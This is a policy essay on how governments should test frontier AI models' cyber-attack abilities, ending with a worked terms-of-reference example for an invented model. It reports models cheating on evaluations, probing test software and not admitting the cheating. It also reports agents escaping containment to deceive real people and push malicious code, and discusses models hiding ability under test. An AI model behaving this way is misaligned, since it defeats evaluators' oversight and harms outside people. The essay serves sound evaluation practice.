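In September 2025 the American center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security, and that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less.

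Comparing DeepSeek's models with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were among the strongest American models, shows which country led. For a business that wants to run a model on its own computers, gpt-oss is the fairest match, because it is the only one of the four American models that anyone can download, as they can DeepSeek's. The framing also deserves a careful check, because the center represents American interests abroad and so has a stake in the result, much as the Japanese electronics industry had a stake in its review of machine translation.

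AISI measures how long open models take to match closed ones. It reported in 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI also reported that a joint British and American test in July found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

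A gap in months is easy for officials to use because it suggests how long they have before anyone can download an ability now available only behind a company's filters. It does not measure the gap in ability, though, because the leading models may be improving faster than before. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

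Suppose that this length doubled every eight months in 2025 and now doubles every four. In 2025, an open model eight months behind could manage tasks half as long as the leader's. Now, an open model five and a half months behind can manage tasks only about 39 percent as long. These doubling times are assumptions, but they show how open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks.

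### Identical conditions or the model's best

Under the network's guidance, testers should always score answers the same way for every model, but whether they should use the same prompts, tools and settings depends on the test's purpose. Identical conditions make a ranking fair, but a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so a low score may reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability.

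In an invented example, model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 70 with the same standard prompts, but model A solves 90 with prompts adapted to it. Comparing the best published scores would put model A ahead, while comparing scores under identical conditions would put model B ahead.

The standard score is closer to what a buyer will get from a model used without much adjustment. The adapted score matters more to an official worried about danger, because an attacker will adjust the setup too. Model B might score higher than 70, since nobody has tried adapted prompts on it.

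Capability elicitation means trying different prompts, tools and settings to get a model to show what it can do. If elicitation is weak, a test is more likely to miss an ability the model has, so a negative result is little evidence that the ability is absent. Too much elicitation can make a model look more capable than it is, because testers who keep adjusting the prompts until the model passes a particular set of tasks may have fitted the prompts to those tasks.

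To prevent this, the network advises testers to divide their tasks into three separate groups. They try things out by hand on two to five tasks, adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set that is typically 70 to 80 percent of the total, and run the final test once on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. The network considers testing on the tuning tasks, as Hearsay-II's team sometimes did in the 1970s, to be among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

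Dividing the tasks makes the final score less certain. With 100 tasks, that score may rest on only 25 of them. If the model solves 15 of the 25, its score is 60 percent, but the true rate could easily lie between about 40 and 80 percent. Testers need to either use many more tasks or publish the range. The companion document NIST AI 800-3 uses the scores of 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method that often measures this uncertainty more precisely.

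Test effort also includes how much computing an agent may use on a task, which testers usually limit. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A failure at a low limit shows only that the model could not succeed with that much computing. Testers who keep the same low limit for years may also miss progress that appears only in long attempts.

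### One success or reliable success

Testers often let a model attempt each task several times, then combine the results into a score. For example, a model might have a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt and get five attempts at each task.

| How the testers count a task as solved | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average over all attempts | 30 percent |
| At least one success in five | 83 percent |
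| A majority of the five succeed | 16 percent |
| All five succeed | 0.2 percent |

The model is the same in every row. An attacker who can try many times needs only one success, so the second row suits questions about misuse, provided that a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker. A hospital that wants a model to read prescriptions needs something close to the last row.

The network advises testers to choose the method that fits what they mean to measure, and to document it.

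Even a low error rate adds up when a user needs every answer to be right. A model that gets 3 percent of its answers wrong at random will answer all five versions of a question correctly only about 86 percent of the time. Users cannot tell in advance which answers will be wrong. In March, researchers at Princeton sent NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

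### Zero Energy and its conditions

The most striking government test of 2026 also requires the closest attention to its conditions. On 1 December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design. The task was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research division.

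In April the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier exercise on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy was much better protected, and its designers had not deliberately included a way to break in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, took control in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 and that an unrelated fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

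Typical runs took longer than the five hours reported in headlines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. If the institute had stopped every run at that point, about half of the successful runs would have failed.

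The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100 percent. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. The difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

Zorz lists the limits that the institute itself described, and they pull in different directions.

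| Condition | What it does to the meaning of the result |
| --- | --- |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | The test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion | The test cannot show whether an intruder would have gone unnoticed for 15 hours |
| Some Windows protections were off because they worked poorly in a simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026 | The network was easier to attack than a fully protected, up-to-date one |
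| A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first taking over the outer machines | The test does not show that the models could have completed that first stage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | The effect could go either way, since a real network has other defences and also more weak points |
| The goal was narrow | Success meant control of one set of systems, not theft of data or damage to a business |
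| The designers had planted no way in | Success is stronger evidence, because the models could not simply look for the designers' intended route |
| No person helped, and testers could have used better supporting software or larger budgets | A skilled attacker working with the model might do more than it did alone |

The setup error is one of these conditions, and it also weakens the seventh, because an accidental opening can help an attacker as much as a planted one. Real networks contain such mistakes, so the error does not make the test unrealistic, but the network tested was weaker than the one the reviewers had approved.

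These conditions make Zero Energy poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a particular bank, and only moderate evidence about the danger to well-defended companies. They matter much less for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with its safeguards off and no defenders, and it failed every time, so these conditions cannot explain why the newer models succeeded. The test is therefore strong evidence of rapid progress.

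Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same reading. The company judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This would contradict AISI's result only if "hardened" meant the same thing in both, and Zero Energy was hardened but lacked several protections.

Of all the test conditions, newspapers most easily omit that the safeguards were switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes this warning in its abstract. The institute had good reasons to test this way, since safeguards can fail, thieves can steal a model, and an open model with similar abilities may appear some months later without any filters. A test with safeguards on would show whether the company's protection works, and an official deciding about a public release needs the results of both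 kinds of test.

### When a model takes a shortcut

A score means little if the model broke the test's rules to get it. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it on cyber tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that goes outside a task's scope or breaks its rules, with or without intent to deceive. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others probed the software that ran the test.

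The institute ran each of five models 475 times. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 percent |

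The gap between the top and bottom of this table is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. AISI found no clear sign that stronger models cheat more. It used another AI model to look for cheating in the records. That model may have missed some cases, so AISI treats these rates as minimums.

An undetected shortcut inflates a model's score. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and looks up the answers to ten more, an automated grader that checks only final answers will report 50. According to AISI, the independent evaluator METR found that cheating significantly affected its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI staff read the records of the institute's own published capability tests by hand, and as far as they know, no cheating has raised a reported score. This check is useful, but it could have missed some shortcuts.

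When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often did not mention the cheating. So testers have to examine what a model did, which takes time that a short review before release may not allow.

When a model cheats on a hacking test by trying to break into the testing software, the test has failed, but the attempt is also evidence that the model will go beyond its instructions to reach a goal. Deleting the run gives a cleaner measure of ability but discards this evidence about behaviour, so institutes should report the two results in separate columns.

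### Realism and containment

Testers want to give models conditions like those a real attacker would have, but those conditions also let a model do real harm. AISI discovered this on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the following week, the institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the models open internet access, as attackers have, and had switched off the developers' filters.

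In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

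By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. There is little reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agents could only complete the task by leaving the permitted area, and nobody had told them to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. But the mistake does not explain every case, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

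It is harder to judge how realistic the test seemed to the model. The network warns that a model may behave differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, and that its silence about them does not prove it was unaware. These signs are hard to hide. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and reconstructed some of its research activities. After the July incident, AISI could not establish when the agent had reasoned as if its targets were real.

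Other testers ran into the same problem by accident. A faulty setup let OpenAI's models reach the public internet on 29 July during a test run by Irregular, and the models exploited a real website, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI said it would review how outside testers request internet access. If models treat a real site as part of the exercise, testers cannot rely on them to recognize the test's boundaries.

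AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It has since tightened control over internet access, added monitoring that can act while a test is running, and changed how it designs tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access used to be a default in this kind of test. It is still allowed, but staff must now justify each use.

Testing a model without internet access makes its failures weaker evidence of safety, because it may have lacked a tool that any attacker could quickly download. Testers can make the test more realistic by installing ordinary tools beforehand or copying selected websites into the sealed network. They cannot copy everything, so a model that would have found something useful elsewhere will look less capable than it is. Successes in a sealed test are more trustworthy, however, because the test removes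 the easiest way to cheat, which is to look up the answer.

The best choice therefore depends on which mistake would be most serious for the review. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers need generous test conditions and strong containment. To compare two models, they can test without open internet access, as long as neither model has it. Singapore's institute adds that customers use whole systems, in which a model works with other software and data, so testing the model alone may not reflect its usefulness or risks in practice.

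Containment also takes time. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. A testing body that has to stop for two months could miss the entire 30-day review that the American order allows.

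## Writing the terms of reference for a model assessment: a worked example

Suppose that an invented company, Saltmarsh, has built a frontier model named Tern and plans to run it on its own computers and sell access. An invented government office, the Model Testing Office, will have Tern for 30 days. That leaves no time to argue about what a test should show, so the commissioner has to settle the framing before the model arrives. The minister worries that criminals with little skill could use Tern to break into small firms. The law lets her allow a general release, limit Tern to customers the government has vetted, or delay the release for 90 days.

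The Office can do much of the work in advance. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration, in which testers describe their planned experiments and even draft the report, and get both approved, before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers quickly shows whether the planned tests can answer the question.

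### The draft charge

| Line | Draft wording | Earlier mistake it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Five days after testing ends, the minister will allow a general release, limit Tern to vetted customers, or delay it for 90 days. The Office will recommend one of these. | The board that endorsed American fusion research in 1987 did not discuss budgets, so the Energy Secretary still did not know what to cut. |
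| Question | Can Tern, working alone or with a user who has no security experience, take over the network of a company with about 50 staff? | Lighthill reported on whether AI was one field, when the Council had to decide on grants and a computer. |
| Exclusions | The Office will not assess weapons risks, loss of control, attacks on well-defended networks, or Saltmarsh's safeguards, on which another team will report. Page one will list these exclusions. | Newspapers reported the cold fusion panel's refusal of a special program and left out its support for modest grants. |
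| Comparison | The Office will compare volunteers who use Tern with similar volunteers who have a search engine with its AI features switched off. | ALPAC set sentences that a 1954 program was built to translate beside later systems' output on an unfamiliar article. |
| Test effort | Testers will run Tern alone 60 times with its safeguards off, ten times on each of six networks, with up to 100 million tokens a run. They will tune their prompts on other networks. | Hearsay-II's test had 22 sentences, and its team reported another score on sentences it had used in development. |
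| Pass mark | Tern exceeds the mark if it succeeds alone in 7 or more of the 60 runs, or if volunteers with Tern succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than those without. It falls below the mark if it never succeeds alone and the volunteers' gain is under 10 points. Any other result is undecided and rules out a general release. | The evaluators of the British hospital budgets never said what result would have counted as failure. |
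| Reviewers | Nobody who has worked for Saltmarsh or a rival in the past two years will score the results. Saltmarsh may correct facts but not conclusions. | Some of the researchers who set ARPA's speech targets later competed to meet them. |
| Expiry | The verdict lapses 90 days after the decision, or when Saltmarsh changes the model, if that is sooner. | A fusion plant by about 2000 remained the legal target in America long after Congress had failed to fund it. |
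| Publication | The Office will publish this charge before testing starts, and its results with the minister's decision. | Britain cut fusion research on the advice of a working party whose report MPs could not read. |

The question depends on who counts as having no security experience. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the skill they need, from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to a level that usually takes more than ten years' experience (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The Office would recruit data analysts and people with similar skills. Before the model arrives, it can test the volunteers who will work without Tern, as long as it has already assigned everyone to a group at random.

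The computing limit also depends on the question. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The Office wants to know what a determined criminal could achieve, so it should use the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on its simulated networks. Even that may be too low, because AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

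### What no successes can show

Suppose that Tern fails every time. A model that succeeds in a fraction *r* of attempts will fail *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
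| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 59 | Just under 5 percent | 99 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 95 percent |
| 299 | Just under 1 percent | 63 percent |

Ten failures are consistent with a model that succeeds one time in four. The Office needs 59 failures, with no successes, to bring the upper bound on the success rate below 5 percent, and the draft charge rounds this up to 60 so that the runs can be split equally among six networks. But at a 5 percent success rate, an attacker who can try 100 times will almost certainly get through.

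An official might want to be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of getting through. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.1 percent, and showing this would take about 2,840 runs without a success. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the runs would cost about $240,000. Time is the bigger obstacle, because if each run took 15 hours, the Office would need about 60 copies of its test network running day and night for the whole month.

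Testers can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* counts progress through a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model averaged 16. If Tern never succeeded but often reached step 30, a slightly better prompt might be enough for it to finish, whereas a model that always stopped at step 5 would be much less worrying. The Office should report the average number of steps completed beside the count of successes.

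The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, so testers must rebuild the networks after every run. In AISI's July incident, some agents had used accounts that an earlier agent left behind. The test uses six networks because sixty runs on one would show only how Tern does on that network, and the minister is worried about thousands of different firms. If Tern succeeded three times, all on the same network, its success rate there would be 30 percent, which the overall average of 5 percent would hide.

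### A pass mark with an undecided zone

The numbers 0 and 7 in the pass mark come from the same kind of calculation. No successes in 60 runs is good evidence that the true success rate is below 5 percent, and seven or more is good evidence that it is above 5 percent. The table shows how often a model working alone would fall in each zone.

| True success rate | No successes | 1 to 6 successes | 7 or more |
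| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 6 percent | Almost never |
| 1 percent | 55 percent | 45 percent | Almost never |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 92 percent | 3 percent |
| 20 percent | Almost never | 3 percent | 97 percent |

A model with a 1 percent success rate has a 45 percent chance of an undecided result, which rules out a general release under the draft charge. Saltmarsh could reasonably call this harsh. The minister can be more lenient, but she has to decide before the test, because the burden of proof determines the outcome when the result is undecided.

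OpenAI put the burden on itself in a similar way. Its published framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. After preliminary tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Publishing the threshold and admitting the doubt were good practice. But the definition leaves "many" and "hardened" undefined, and people can read such words generously, as they did with Harpy's five speakers.

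### One set of results, four verdicts

Suppose that the Office finishes its tests with these results:

- Tern, working alone, takes over a network in 3 of 60 runs.
- Professional security testers, given two days, succeed in 16 of 20 attempts.
- Eleven of 40 volunteers succeed with Tern's help, and 1 of 40 without it.

| Framing | What a press release could truthfully say | Decision it seems to support |
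| --- | --- | --- |
| Against an expert | Professionals succeed 80 percent of the time and Tern 5 percent | General release |
| Against a novice | People without security experience were eleven times as likely to succeed with Tern | Limited release or delay |
| One try | Tern fails 19 times out of 20 | General release |
| Many tries | At Tern's measured rate, 100 attempts have a 99 percent chance of at least one success | Limited release or delay |

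Comparing Tern with experts would help a firm wondering whether Tern could replace its hired security testers, but the minister did not ask about that.

Whether to count one try or many depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to break into one particular company may get only a few attempts before its staff notice. AISI's networks in April had no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts look easier than they are. But a criminal who will accept any victim can try 100 firms. If those firms resemble the test networks, Tern would break into about five.

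Three successes in 60 runs are consistent with a true rate from 1 to 14 percent. Even at 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be nearly two in three.

The draft charge specifies which comparison counts. Tern's own 3 successes fall in the undecided range, but the volunteers did 25 percentage points better with its help, well over the threshold of 10. The Office should therefore recommend against a general release, and Saltmarsh knew before the test that this result would lead to that recommendation.

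### How long the verdict lasts

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two models it tested in April exceeded both trends. The evaluator METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

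| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

The Office should choose about three months if it wants a verdict to lapse before the longest task that models can manage has grown by much more than half. AISI warns that its longest estimates are based on only six tasks and that its curve is not a prediction, but its results on simulated networks also suggest rapid progress. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and less than eight months later it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one.

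The institute's own tests can go out of date faster than it can replace them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest network took five months to build and that the models beat it on their first try. An office that waits for a test to fail before starting the next one may have no useful test for months.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that models would reach 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected models to manage three-hour software tasks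 with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. This record is a reason to let verdicts about what models can do expire quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon their abilities will cause harm.

The Office tested only Tern, so it can report that "Tern did not take over our networks" but has no basis for saying that "AI cannot take over such networks." The first statement stays true of the version tested, although users may later find better prompts and tools for it. The broader claim may be false as soon as another company releases a model.

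A verdict on a single model lapses mainly because new versions come out. AISI later tested an updated Mythos Preview, which completed the small network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Chance could easily explain that rise, but the update also completed a second network that no model had finished before. The Office therefore needs a rule for updates. It cannot fully review every small change, but it could run a two-day check on each one and reopen the case if the results improve by a set amount.

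Restrictions should lapse too. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, so limiting Tern to vetted customers would give other companies roughly that long to repair their defences. After that, criminals could probably download a similar model. The minister should use those months, because a restriction that continued beyond them would burden Saltmarsh without protecting anyone.

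A 90-day expiry would overwhelm the Office if every renewal took another 30 days, but renewals can be much shorter because the networks, volunteers' baseline and scoring already exist. The testers only need to repeat the 60 runs with the best tools available at the time.

Readers of old assessments also need to know when to stop relying on them. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a security firm's summary, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. If each assessment had an expiry date on its first page, the government would not have to announce later that it was out of date.

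### Wording the finding, the inference and the recommendation

AISI's April report on Mythos Preview is a good example. AISI first gave the result, 3 successes in 10 attempts, and then inferred that the model is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. It wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it put its advice to organizations in a separate section. Because it had left that question open, AISI had nothing to retract when it reported in December that other models had beaten a hardened network.

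The Office could write its conclusions about Tern in the same way.

| Part | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | With its safeguards off, Tern took over a test network in 3 of 60 runs. Eleven of 40 volunteers without security experience succeeded with its help, and 1 of 40 succeeded without it. |
| Inference | Tern probably helps such people to break into small, weakly defended companies. The true gain in their success rate could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percentage points. The Office does not know whether Tern would help against a company whose staff respond to alarms. |
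| Recommendation | The minister should limit Tern to vetted customers for 90 days and ask the Office to test it again before then. |

Keeping the three apart lets people disagree about one without rejecting the others. Saltmarsh might accept the count of successes and argue that the volunteers were unusually able. A member of parliament might accept the inference and still think the benefits of a general release outweigh the danger. If the Office wrote only "Tern is too dangerous to release", nobody could tell which point was in dispute.

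Scores also need ranges. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could be between 74 and 89 percent, so a rival with 87 right answers may be no better. The British and American institutes followed this practice in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows 95 percent ranges on its chart of scores.

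### Whether a fixed mark invites gaming

A company that knows the pass mark can aim just below it. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting evaluations may encourage gaming, and Harpy's team honestly met its target by exploiting what the target left unspecified.

Knowing the test is much more dangerous than knowing the mark. If Saltmarsh knows that Tern will exceed the mark at seven successes in 60 runs, it still has to guess what the six networks contain. ISED suggests withholding a large part of any test set, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. New material also helps. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on the rebuilt ExploitBench.

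Saltmarsh could also train Tern to do worse at taking over networks. If this removes the ability, the pass mark has worked as intended. If the ability remains but doesn't show in the tests, testers may find signs of it in the records, such as runs that stop one step short of success. They could also retrain a copy on similar tasks to see whether the ability quickly returns, provided that Saltmarsh agrees or the law requires it. Hidden ability is the hardest kind of gaming to rule out, and no wording of the pass mark can prevent it.

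A fixed pass mark can also make testers ignore things nobody expected. In AISI's hardest test, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its networks before. The Office should record such observations in a separate section. It can use them to warn the minister and to write the next charge, but not to change whether Tern passed.

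Without a fixed mark, the pressure would remain, because Saltmarsh and its critics would argue about the mark after seeing the results. A mark that lasts 90 days also gives companies less time to build to it than a permanent one would.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing the results would help some criminals, who would learn that Tern can break into small firms and that they should keep trying. But they could find this out by trying it themselves, at perhaps $85 a run, whereas the owner of a small firm is unlikely to run such a test and would learn of the danger only from the published results.

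The details of how Tern succeeded would help an attacker most. ISED recommends sorting information by audience, which the Office could do as follows.

| Audience | What it receives |
| --- | --- |
| The public | The charge, the pass mark, the number of runs, the results with their ranges, how the Office built and checked its test networks, and any ties between the reviewers and Saltmarsh |
| Allied governments' testing institutes | The above, with the networks' layout and the prompts, under agreed controls |
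| Saltmarsh | The records of successful runs, so that it can improve its safeguards |

If Tern finds an unknown flaw in software that companies use, the Office should tell the software's maker first and publish nothing about the flaw until a fix is available. The Office can still publish the number of successes on time, because that number does not reveal where the flaw is.
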